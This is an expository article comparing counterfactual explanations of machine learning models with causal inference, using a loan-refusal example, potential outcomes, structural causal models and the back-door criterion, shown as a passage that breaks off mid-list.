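# Whether Counterfactual Explanations of Predictive Models Support Causal Claims

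## Two meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is an if-then statement whose "if" part did not come true, such as "if she had left earlier, she would have caught the train". Two research fields build on such statements. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, uses "counterfactual" to mean an outcome, such as the health a patient would have had without the drug she took. Explainable AI, which tries to account for the outputs of machine learning systems, uses it to mean an input, such as the figures a loan application would have needed for the system to approve it. Sentences from the two fields can look identical but rest on different evidence. Someone who reads a statement about inputs as one about outcomes may believe that a change in her life would bring about a result, when the evidence shows only that a computer program gives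 a different answer to a different number.

### One loan application, two questions

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan and the bank turns her down. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people in her position, "With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan."

The refusal comes from a predictive model, a function that a computer has fitted to the records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, savings and age, and an outcome, here whether the borrower repaid. Fitting means adjusting the function until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A new applicant has features but no outcome yet, so the bank enters her features into the model to get a prediction. If the bank then refuses her the loan, there will never be an outcome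 to record.

Here, x stands for the applicant's features, f for the model, ŷ = f(x) for the prediction, and y for the real outcome. It is easy to mistake ŷ for y, and much of the confusion about counterfactual explanations comes from this mistake.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed set of inputs x′, usually close to x, for which f returns a different output. It supports a claim about the model, that changing an input changes ŷ. To say whether the applicant would have repaid if she had really earned £45,000, we need a claim about the world, that changing her actual income would change y.

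Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a claim about the model. It states that the model returned a score because the variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if some of those values had been different and all the others had stayed the same. They adapted this from a condition in the theory of knowledge, giving it the form "If q were false, S would not believe p", with the model in the place of the believer S. Such a statement describes what S believes, and S can be wrong. In their example, someone finds a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. If that person had a different birthday, the extra trust would disappear, but the person would be just as honest.

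They also had reasons for leaving causes out. An accurate causal model of, say, a patient's age, pregnancies and body mass index is hard to build and hard to explain to a layperson. One important use of the explanations, checking the record for mistakes, doesn't need a causal model. If a clerk typed £30,000 when the applicant's payslip showed £45,000, correcting the entry changes nothing else about her, so it is right to hold everything else constant. That may not be right if she takes a better-paid job, because the move could change other things about her too.

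### Potential outcomes

Statisticians usually express claims about the world in terms of potential outcomes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's work on field trials in 1923 and to Donald Rubin, who made it popular in the 1970s. If an income of £45,000 is the treatment and an income of £30,000 is the control, a borrower has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what she would do with the higher income, and Y(0), what she would do with the lower one. Her treatment effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, an effect of 1 means that she would default with the lower income but repay with the higher one.

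Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes the remedy as observing many units instead of one. Researchers therefore mostly estimate averages, either the average treatment effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)] over a whole population or the conditional average treatment effect E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] among people with the same measured features.

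This problem does not arise for a predictive model, because an analyst can enter the same application with £30,000 and then with £45,000 and compare the two predictions. Explainable AI can therefore support claims about individuals with a confidence that is rare in causal inference, but only claims about the model's prediction, ŷ.

Comparing average outcomes can mislead, because the people who got a treatment may differ from those who did not. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this with 700 patients with kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of its 350 cases and a small puncture in 83% of its 350, so the puncture looks better overall. But open surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93% to 87%) and for large stones (73% to 69%). Doctors had used open surgery on 77% of the large stones and only 24% of the small ones, and large stones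 are harder to treat either way. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A model that used only the type of operation would predict a higher success rate for the puncture, and this would be correct as a prediction, because patients who had the puncture did recover more often.

To get from such records to an effect, one needs assumptions. The potential outcomes framework has four standard ones.

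Consistency means that the outcome we observe under a treatment is the potential outcome for that treatment, so Y = Y(t) whenever T = t. This requires every version of the treatment to have the same effect on the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives body mass index as a problem case, since diet, exercise and surgery all lower it but may affect lifespan differently. Income has the same problem. A promotion, a second job and a year of overtime can each raise someone's income to £45,000, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on repayment.

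No interference means that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. Vaccination violates this assumption because my chance of getting flu goes down if my friends get flu shots.

Unconfoundedness means that treatment T is independent of the potential outcomes given the measured variables X, written {Y(1), Y(0)} ⊥ T | X. In the kidney stone example, this holds if, among patients with stones of the same size, no other factor affected both the choice of operation and recovery.

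Overlap means that every kind of person could have received either treatment, that is, 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) explains that without overlap, some outcomes could never be observed. If doctors had performed open surgery on every large stone, the records would contain no large stone treated by puncture, and collecting more such records would not make the comparison possible.

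Under these four assumptions the average effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions together determine it uniquely. To calculate it, we take the difference within each group and average the differences, weighted by group size. About 51% of the 700 patients had small stones, so open surgery comes out roughly 5 percentage points ahead, whereas the raw comparison put it about 5 points behind. The calculation is easy, but unconfoundedness is hard to justify because the data cannot directly test it.

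### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed another way to write down causal assumptions. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. If education raises both income and the chance of repayment, arrows run from education to both, and education is a confounder. If income affects repayment through savings, savings are a mediator.

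A structural causal model adds to the arrows an equation for each variable, which calculates its value from its causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution for the noise. The noise term represents unmeasured influences, which can make the values differ between two people with the same causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes, and leaves every other equation unchanged. The value of Y in the altered model is a potential outcome. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, the two frameworks give the same causal effects as long as they describe the same units.

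Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a small model that fits the refused applicant well. Their subject is recourse, the actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. In standardised units, the two equations are

income = U₁

spending = α × income + U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are noise terms and α is the share of any extra income that people spend. The bank grants the loan if income minus spending is at least 1. The applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. The gap is 0.5, so the bank refuses.

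Plečko and colleagues do not specify a value for α, so this example uses 0.4. Would the bank have granted the loan if her income had been 1.5? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps.

1. Infer the noise (Pearl calls this abduction). Her spending was 0.5, of which income accounts for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. So U₂ = 0.1. She spends slightly more than is typical for her income.
2. Set the variable (action). Replace the equation for income with income = 1.5.
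3. Recompute (prediction). Spending is now 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. The gap is 0.8, and the bank still refuses.

A counterfactual explanation of the same decision would hold spending at 0.5, so that an income of 1.5 gives a gap of exactly 1 and gets the loan. This is correct as a claim about the model, because the bank's rule approves an applicant with those two figures. But if she earned more, her spending would rise too, so an income of 1.5 would not get her the loan. She needs an increase in income of 0.5 / (1 − α), or about 0.83, and if α is 1 or more, no increase is enough.

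The method also applies to real outcomes, not only to the bank's decision, provided somebody can write the equation for the outcome. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) give the example of a student named Joe, whose exam score depends on time in a remedial programme and on homework: score = 0.7 × programme + 0.4 × homework + noise. Joe has 0.5 for the programme, 1 for homework and a score of 1.5, all in standard deviations above the mean. The programme and homework account for 0.75 of his score, so his noise term is the remaining 0.75. If he had done double the homework, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

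Skipping the first step changes the answer. With the noise at its average of zero, the equation gives 1.15, the expected score of students who have Joe's programme time and whose homework someone has set to 2. That is less than Joe scored with half the homework. Including the 0.75 makes the calculation specific to Joe, whether it comes from talent, a good night's sleep, a lucky choice of questions or something else.

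Even with a causal model, the "if" can be read in more than one way. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, contrast the interventional reading used above, which keeps the noise and overrides an equation, with a backtracking reading, which keeps all the equations and attributes the changed value to different noise. On the backtracking reading, the applicant with the higher income would have had a different background, and perhaps different spending habits too. De Aguas and Jullum connect interventions with deciding what to do, and backtracking with diagnosing which circumstances would have had to differ.

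### Pearl's three levels

The gap between Joe's 1.9 and the average of 1.15 is one of the distinctions that Pearl sorts into a hierarchy of three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives each level its own kind of question and its own notation. In the case of loans they look like this:

| Level | Expression | Question |
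|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | How often do borrowers who earn £45,000 repay? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | How often would borrowers repay if something set their income to £45,000? |
| Counterfactual | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | This borrower earned £30,000 and defaulted. Would she have repaid on £45,000? |

Pearl's main point is that a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. A shop cannot work out from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because whatever led to high prices in the past may also have affected what customers did. It can find out with an experiment. But an experiment cannot show how the people who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can run the same people through the trial again. Causal assumptions can supply the missing information. In the kidney-stone example, the assumption of unconfoundedness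 took the place of random assignment, which the records lacked.

Pearl places machine learning from data alone at the level of association, however elaborate the method. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a version of his table that still puts supervised learning, the kind that produces a loan model, at that level. The bank's f estimates how repayment is associated with the features in past records. A counterfactual explanation of f is therefore worded like a claim at the top level, that of counterfactuals, but for repayment it has only evidence of association.

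Researchers have also conflated the two meanings. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) treats counterfactual explanations as the highest level of interpretability and introduces them with the expression P(y_x | x′, y′). It then describes the method of Wachter and colleagues, which searches for a nearby input with a different prediction and has no structural equations and no noise to infer. The label "counterfactual" is defensible if y is the model's output, because the function f is a complete, noise-free equation for ŷ and its inputs can be set at will, but it is wrong if y is the real outcome. De Aguas and Jullum correctly note that a structural counterfactual compares two worlds under a causal model, which an altered list of features from an explanation method does not do by itself.

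### The closest world

Both uses owe something to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's 1973 account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues treat the closest world as the smallest change to the inputs that gives the desired answer. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) turns the same idea, which Robert Stalnaker shares with Lewis, into a logical definition for classifiers. Rubin's 1974 account of potential outcomes defines the effect of a treatment as a difference between two outcomes, without using distances between worlds.

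Pearl also dropped the distance. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) explains why with the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". Most people accept this sentence, but a world in which Nixon presses the button and someone has disconnected the switch is far more like ours than a world in ruins. A theory based on overall resemblance therefore wrongly judges the sentence false. Pearl's model changes only what is needed for the button to be pressed, then uses the existing mechanisms to determine what follows.

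Wachter and colleagues compare their method to Pearl's because both alter a variable directly, but the methods differ in how they handle the effects of that change. Wachter and colleagues' method measures closeness between lists of features. By that measure, an applicant with an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.5 is closer to the real applicant than one with an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.7, even though the mechanism linking income to spending would produce 0.7.

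### Fixing the "if" or fixing the "then"

Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare the two fields most directly, in *From What Ifs to Insights*. They found that researchers in causal inference tend to use "counterfactual" for an outcome, while those in explainable AI tend to use it for a set of inputs. They proposed defining it for both fields as an if-then statement in which the "if" part, the treatment or the input values, did not occur and the "then" part is the potential outcome. In causal inference, researchers choose the "if" and estimate the "then". For example, they might choose an advertisement and estimate how many more people bought the product because of it. For a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm starts with a fixed "then", such as an approved loan, and searches for an "if" that leads to it.

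Their recruitment example shows how different the resulting questions can be. In causal inference, the question is whether race affects the chance of an interview. One candidate learns from a counterfactual explanation that the model would have moved her from "rejected" to "invited" if her résumé had included Python and AI.

An estimated effect helps someone decide whether to adopt a treatment or policy, while an explanation helps a person understand a decision about her or helps a developer find a fault in the model. Causal inference estimates a difference between outcomes, nearly always averaged over a group, whereas explainable AI looks for a combination of feature values for one individual. The standards of quality also have little in common. Causal researchers report standard errors and test how robust their estimates are. Developers of explanations measure whether the suggested change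 is realistic, how close it is to the original, how few features it involves and whether it survives changes to the model. None of these measures of explanations involves the real outcome, so an explanation can do well on all of them and still be useless as a guide to who repays.

Shmueli and colleagues label the relationship behind an explanation "correlation", yet they also write that the explanation describes what causes the model to make its prediction. Both descriptions are right because they apply to different relationships. The inputs cause the model's prediction, but their link to the real outcome is whatever association the training data contained.

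The two fields differ most in what they have to assume. Causal inference assumes consistency, no interference, unconfoundedness and overlap. These assumptions concern the process that generated the data, and Shmueli and colleagues warn that they are strong and may fail in practice. A counterfactual explanation needs an existing model that always returns the same output for the same input. Some methods also need the training data or access to the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each input. The bank can quickly check whether these requirements are met.

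## How counterfactual explanations are generated, and what they prove about the model

A generator alters the applicant's figures, runs the model on them, and repeats this until the model gives the desired output for figures as close as possible to the real ones. Whoever builds the generator decides what "close" means and which alterations to allow, and these decisions affect both the explanation and what it proves.

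### Searching for the nearest input

In training, a computer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues reverse this. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input x′ to minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the applicant's real figures. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term. If λ is small, the search stays close to the applicant and misses the target, so Wachter and colleagues raise λ until the output is close enough. They also start the search from several random points and keep the best result, since a single run can get stuck.

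For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it means that a £1,000 change counts as small if the feature varies by tens of thousands and large if it hardly varies. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

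The search is simple enough to do by hand for a linear credit score. Suppose a bank awards 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 5 points for each £1,000 of savings, and lends to anyone with at least 110 points. The applicant earns £30,000 and has savings of £4,000, so she has 80 points and needs 30 more. Let the MAD be £10,000 for income and £2,000 for savings. One MAD of income is then worth 20 points and one MAD of savings only 10, so the shortest route is to raise income and leave savings alone. If u is the rise in income, counted in MADs, the loss is

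λ (20u − 30)² + u

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = 1.5 − 1/(800λ). (If λ is below 1/1200, the best x′ is the applicant herself.) Raising λ has this effect:

| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | £32,500 | 85 |
| 0.01 | £43,750 | 107.5 |
| 0.1 | £44,875 | 109.75 |
| 1 | £44,988 | 109.98 |

The income approaches £45,000 from below, so the bank can round up and tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

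A different distance measure would have given the same applicant a different explanation, even with the same scoring rule. If we square each difference after dividing by the MAD, the nearest input has an income of £42,000 and savings of £5,200. If we keep the original formula but the bank's customers vary more in their savings, with a MAD of £5,000, the nearest input leaves her income unchanged and raises her savings to £10,000.

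Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance affected the explanations they generated for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With a squared distance that ignored the features' different scales, the search produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although the five students shown had real averages between 2.4 and 3.7. With the MAD distance, the grade averages did not change and the explanations became readable, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

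### Several answers at once

The nearest counterfactual may be of no use to the person who gets it, for example if it changes her age. DiCE, a popular open-source generator, therefore looks for several different counterfactuals together. Mothilal and Tan (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give its loss for n counterfactuals c₁ to cₙ as

(1/n) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/n) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ diversity(c₁, …, cₙ)

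Here y is the desired output and yloss is the penalty for missing it. The two averages correspond to the two terms of the earlier loss. The new term, diversity, is the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have little in common. Diversity is subtracted, so more varied sets have a lower loss.

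Suppose our applicant asks for two counterfactuals, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the settings that Mothilal and Tan used. Raising her income to £45,000 is a change of 1.5 MADs, and raising her savings to £10,000 instead is a change of 3. Two copies of the income counterfactual have an average distance of 1.5, no diversity and a loss of 0.75. One of each has an average distance of 2.25 and a loss of 1.125 − (1 − s²). The mixed pair has the lower loss if 1 − s² is more than 0.375, which is true for any s below about 0.79.

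### Staying close to real data

Neither loss rules out combinations of values that no real person has. Wachter and colleagues note that researchers had already used almost the same search to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to see. The altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. With tabular data, the search can likewise produce an impossible person, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

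One remedy is to search with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each row of the table into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the row from its code. Because the decoder has learned to rebuild real rows, decoding a nearby code usually produces a realistic row. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) uses this in a generator named C-CHVAE, which encodes the applicant, picks random codes a short distance away, decodes them and runs the classifier on the results. If none of them changes the classifier's prediction, it searches farther away. Features such as age stay fixed, and the encoder takes them into account so that the search stays among similar people.

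Pawelczyk and colleagues tested C-CHVAE on 10,000 artificial points in three clusters, with a classifier that labeled a point positive whenever x₂ was above 6 and did not use x₁. For points in the lower right cluster, two older generators raised only x₂, which put their counterfactuals in the upper right corner, where the data-generating process produces no points. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were in regions where data were dense. On a real credit dataset, its suggestions were also less likely to be outliers, by up to 20 percentage points, but they required larger changes from people. They measured these changes in percentiles, so moving from the 40th percentile of income to the 95th counts as 55.

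In the artificial example, a point in the lower right cluster must change in x₁ as well as x₂ to reach a populated region where x₂ is above 6, even though x₁ has no effect on the classifier. A realistic counterfactual can therefore include changes that do not affect the output.

Newer generators use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025), the classifier's gradient pushes the row towards the desired output at each step, while the gradient of the distance pulls it back towards the original. This works for numbers, but a category such as "married" has no gradient. Trying every combination is impractical, since ten features with five categories each already give almost ten million. The method instead represents a category during the search as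 a blend, such as 70% married and 30% single, and turns the blend into a single category at the end.

Realism does not make a change causal, because data density shows only which values occur together. This is association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. If people with higher incomes also have more savings, a realistic counterfactual will raise both, whether income raises savings or age raises both. Realism also does not correct what the model has learned. In the kidney stone data, changing a record from open surgery to puncture is realistic, and a model that used only the type of operation would predict a better result, even though open surgery had better results for both small and large stones.

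### A perfect experiment on the model

As a claim about the model, a counterfactual explanation has better evidence than almost any claim in medicine or economics, because the model is a function that a computer can run on any input. The four assumptions that researchers have to defend in causal inference hold automatically. Typing 45,000 into the income field is the same treatment whatever the reason for typing it. One applicant's row does not affect another's output. The analyst chooses the value, so no confounder can influence the choice, and she can try any value on any row.

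The analyst must test the version of the model that made the decision, and the model must not contain randomness. She must also recalculate any inputs that depend on the one she changes. If the bank's software calculates a debt-to-income ratio from the income field, then raising income without updating the ratio tests a row that the software would never produce.

The experiment proves that f(x) and f(x′) differ. If x and x′ differ only in income, then the change in income changed the output, given the applicant's other figures. If they differ in four features, we know only that the four changes together changed the output. The result does not extend to untested inputs. In a nonlinear model, approval at £45,000 does not guarantee approval at £46,000.

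In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, while those for the white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the network's treatment of the Black students depended on race. This follows from the distance measure they used. If race had made no difference, changing it back would have given the same output at a smaller distance, and the search should have found that input instead. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race made no difference, because changing other features may have reached the target output at a smaller distance.

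A generator like C-CHVAE measures distance between latent codes, and it can change a feature that the model does not use. The otherwise valid inference that the model uses a feature because the counterfactual changed it therefore fails. If the counterfactual changes a person's race, for example, the analyst needs to restore the original race and run the model again to see whether that change affected the prediction.

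### Many valid answers

Our applicant's refusal has infinitely many counterfactual explanations. Any combination of income and savings that adds up to 110 points provides one, and all of them are equally true of the model. The choice of distance measure determines which one is reported, but it does not make the reported features more important to the model than the rest.

A further problem arises if the bank could just as well have used another model. Suppose that savings followed income exactly among past borrowers, so that everyone earning £30,000 had £4,000 in savings, everyone earning £40,000 had £6,000, and so on in a straight line. The three rules below would then have made the same decision about every past borrower, so they would be equally accurate on those records and the bank could not use the records to choose between them.

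| The bank lends if | Nearest counterfactual for the applicant |
|---|---|
| 2 × income + 5 × savings is at least 110 (in £1,000s) | Income of £45,000 |
| Income is at least £40,000 | Income of £40,000 |
| Savings are at least £6,000 | Savings of £6,000 |

Equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. These rules disagree about anyone who earns £45,000 but has saved only £4,000, whom the savings rule would refuse. A replacement model may therefore refuse an applicant who followed the first model's advice, even if the two models are equally accurate.

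Requiring the counterfactual to be realistic helps here. An income of £40,000 with savings of £6,000 lies on the line of past borrowers, and all three rules accept it. But someone who reads "with an income of £40,000 and savings of £6,000, you would have got the loan" cannot tell whether the bank's rule uses income, savings or both.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of counterfactuals can also show how much a single feature matters. Mothilal and Tan take their definitions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular event. They illustrate the definitions with a model that outputs 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. For an input of three 1s, the sum is 0.6. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output, so x₁ = 1 is a "but-for" cause. Changing x₂ to 0 lowers the sum only to 0.5, so the output stays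 1. Halpern's broader definition still counts x₂ = 1 as a cause, because changing x₂ would flip the output if x₃ were 0. No single feature is sufficient for an output of 1, since even x₁ contributes only 0.4.

Real models have too many inputs to check like this, so Mothilal and Tan estimate both properties with a generator:

- **Necessity** is the share of requested counterfactuals that the generator finds when only this feature may change.
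- **Sufficiency** is the share it finds when every feature may change, minus the share it finds when this feature must stay as it is.

"Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Our applicant's income counts as necessary for her refusal because some other income would have got her the loan, although a lower one would not. Her savings are necessary in the same sense. Neither is sufficient for the refusal, because she could get the loan by changing one while the other stays fixed.

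Mothilal and Tan used these measures to check LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each feature an importance score. They took 200 test cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. In the German-Credit data, which have 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and their necessity was often below 30%. The other 17 features together reached almost 100%. That comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against 17, but the sufficiency results don't have this problem. In German-Credit and Adult-Income, holding a top feature fixed made almost no difference to how many counterfactuals the generators found, so its sufficiency was close to zero.

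The exception was LendingClub, where the grade that the lender gives each loan dominates the other features. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but even here sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE.

They also ranked features by how often the generators changed them. In German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most, in 98% of cases, were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. The disagreement was worse for a model with 222 features that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit, where LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated. Someone who looked only at LIME might have thought this model fair because LIME ranked demographic features low, but DiCE showed that changing them could alter the prediction.

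Necessity and sufficiency scores depend partly on the method used to generate the counterfactuals. On LendingClub, the method of Wachter and colleagues often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals with the top feature fixed, and the formula counted those failures as sufficiency. A failed search may mean that no counterfactual exists or that the method missed one. A high necessity score is better evidence than a high sufficiency score because it comes from successful searches, which show that counterfactuals exist.

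### Is this causal understanding?

Some researchers deny that counterfactual explanations give causal knowledge at all. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the algorithms and concluded that the major ones produce "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships". They object that the algorithms have no basis in a formal theory of causation, and therefore doubt that the explanations can provide "causability", meaning how well an explanation conveys causal understanding to a human expert.

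The philosopher Sam Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Baron asks only about causes of the model's output, not causes in the world that the data describe. If a counterfactual changes one feature, that feature meets Woodward's definition. If it changes twenty, we can treat the twenty as a single variable that meets it. So every counterfactual explanation identifies at least one cause of the model's output.

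The approach cannot guarantee a complete list of causes, because it reports only the nearest changes. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to contest a decision. Baron imagines a bank that deliberately defines distance so that a change of race always counts as further than any other change. The bank's explanations would all be true and would never mention race, even if race affected every decision. A rule that explanations must suggest only feasible changes has the same effect, even if adopted with good intentions.

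Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical suggestions. The full list of causes requires testing every group of features at every combination of values. Twenty features form more than a million groups, and Baron accepts that nobody has yet shown that this computation is feasible. His definition of "part of a cause" is also too broad. It covers any feature that is not a cause by itself but is one in combination with others. This includes x₁ in C-CHVAE's artificial example, which the model doesn't use, because changing x₁ and x₂ together flips the output. Halpern's definition excludes x₁ by requiring that no smaller part of the group be enough to flip the output.

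Baron is right about the model, but his argument doesn't answer the charge of spurious correlation if that charge is about the world. Outside the model, the link between income and repayment may still not be causal.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further than either side and describes explainable AI as "causality in disguise". He sorts the field's questions into six, about the data, the model and individual decisions. He then presents two theorems, the first being that anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six correctly, and the second that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one will get at least one wrong. The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi also defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model, so the theorems follow almost immediately. He replies that they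 are not a tautology because they set an ideal to aim for, as the best possible classifier does in prediction.

That is a fair defence of the ideal, but it does not specify which causal model a question requires. Karimi distinguishes a causal model of the world from a causal model of the predictive model. To answer "why did the program refuse me?", the bank needs the second, which is the program itself, and it already has that. Only questions about real changes, such as what would happen if the applicant took a better-paid job, require a causal model of the world. Karimi acknowledges that such a model is hard to get, since the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited observational data may fit several causal graphs.

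### Five things with one name

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "counterfactual", which covers several kinds of statement even when it refers only to a model. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties one might want from a generator and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. The properties that can coexist lead to five types of explanation.

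Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach whenever the weather is hot. It picks the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. The table lists the explanations of each type that consist of a single value, for two friends.

| Type | What it states | Mild, climbing: mountains | Freezing, reading: cinema |
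|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without this value gets this answer | None | None |
| Local necessary | Any change to this value of hers changes the answer | Mild; climbing | None |
| Global sufficient | Every case with this value gets a different answer | Hot; reading | Hot |
| Sceptical sufficient | As above, using only values she does not have now | Hot; reading | Hot |
| Credulous sufficient | Giving her this value changes her answer | Hot; freezing; reading; skiing | Hot; skiing |

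The global and sceptical sufficient types differ only for combinations of values, where a global reason may include a value she already has.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no generator can, for every classifier, always return an explanation built from the person's own values such that every change to those values changes the answer. The friend who likes reading shows why. She would still go to the cinema if the weather were mild, if she liked climbing, or if the weather were mild and she liked skiing, so no such explanation exists for her. It is also impossible to always return an explanation made only of new values that guarantee a different answer in every case.

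Nearly all existing generators, including those that minimise a distance, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These are the weakest of the five types of explanation, but at least one always exists if the generator may change any feature. "Skiing" is an example for the friend who likes reading. If she liked skiing instead, she would go to the mountains in freezing weather, but a friend who likes skiing goes to the cinema when it is mild. "With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan" is of the same type. It is true of an applicant with £4,000 in savings, but someone with the same income and only £1,000 saved would have 95 points, and the bank would refuse the loan.

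## When a change in the prediction estimates a real effect

Suppose the bank replaces its points score with an estimated chance of repayment, and lends to anyone at 80% or above. The model gives the applicant 70% with her income of £30,000 and 82% with an income of £45,000, leaving her other figures unchanged. It is certain that the model's estimate rises by 12 percentage points. That rise also estimates how much a higher income would improve her actual chance of repaying, but only if several conditions hold. These conditions concern the people in the training data and the choice of features, so the bank can't check them by running the model.

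### From a prediction to a potential outcome

T denotes the feature that changes, here income, and C denotes all the other features in the model. Models are usually trained to minimise squared error or, for yes-or-no outcomes, a similar penalty called cross-entropy. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring feature importance, notes that a model fitted in either way estimates a conditional expectation, the average outcome among people with the same features. For example, if seven of ten borrowers with the same features repaid (1) and three defaulted (0), predicting a for all ten gives an average squared error of 0.7(1 − a)² + 0.3a², which is smallest at their average outcome, a = 0.7.

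Assume that training succeeded, so that f returns exactly this average. Then

f(t, c) = E[Y | T = t, C = c]

= E[Y(t) | T = t, C = c], by consistency

= E[Y(t) | C = c], by unconfoundedness.

Here unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same other features, those who earn £45,000 would have repaid just as often on £30,000 as those who do earn £30,000. Repeating these steps for a second income t′ and subtracting gives

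f(t′, c) − f(t, c) = E[Y(t′) − Y(t) | C = c].

The left side is a change in the prediction and the right side is a conditional average treatment effect. If there is no overlap, for instance because no borrower with the applicant's other features earns £45,000, the records don't determine f at that point and the model has to extrapolate.

Unconfoundedness also restricts what C may contain. Savings, for example, are partly a consequence of income. If two borrowers have each saved £4,000, one on an income of £30,000 and the other on £45,000, the higher earner probably spends more freely and would have saved less than £4,000 on £30,000. The two therefore differ in their potential outcomes, even if income and repayment have no common cause. Holding savings fixed also leaves out any benefit of a higher income that comes through savings. A model meant to estimate the whole effect of income should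 therefore exclude consequences of income and consequences of repayment.

The kidney stone records meet all the conditions if stone size is the only confounder. In a model that uses both stone size and operation, changing the recorded operation from puncture to open surgery for a patient with a large stone raises the prediction by 4 points, which is the real average effect for such patients.

Even then, the result is an average over people who share the applicant's features, and she may differ from them in ways nobody recorded. A counterfactual explanation also shows only that the decision flipped. Even a 2-point effect, from 79% to 81%, would flip it.

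### The back-door criterion

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proposed using causal graphs to work out whether an analyst's assumptions are enough to identify an effect without an experiment. The best-known test of this kind is the back-door criterion, which implies unconfoundedness. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path from T to Y is one that begins with an arrow into T. The other features C meet the criterion if

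1. C contains no consequence of T, direct or indirect, and
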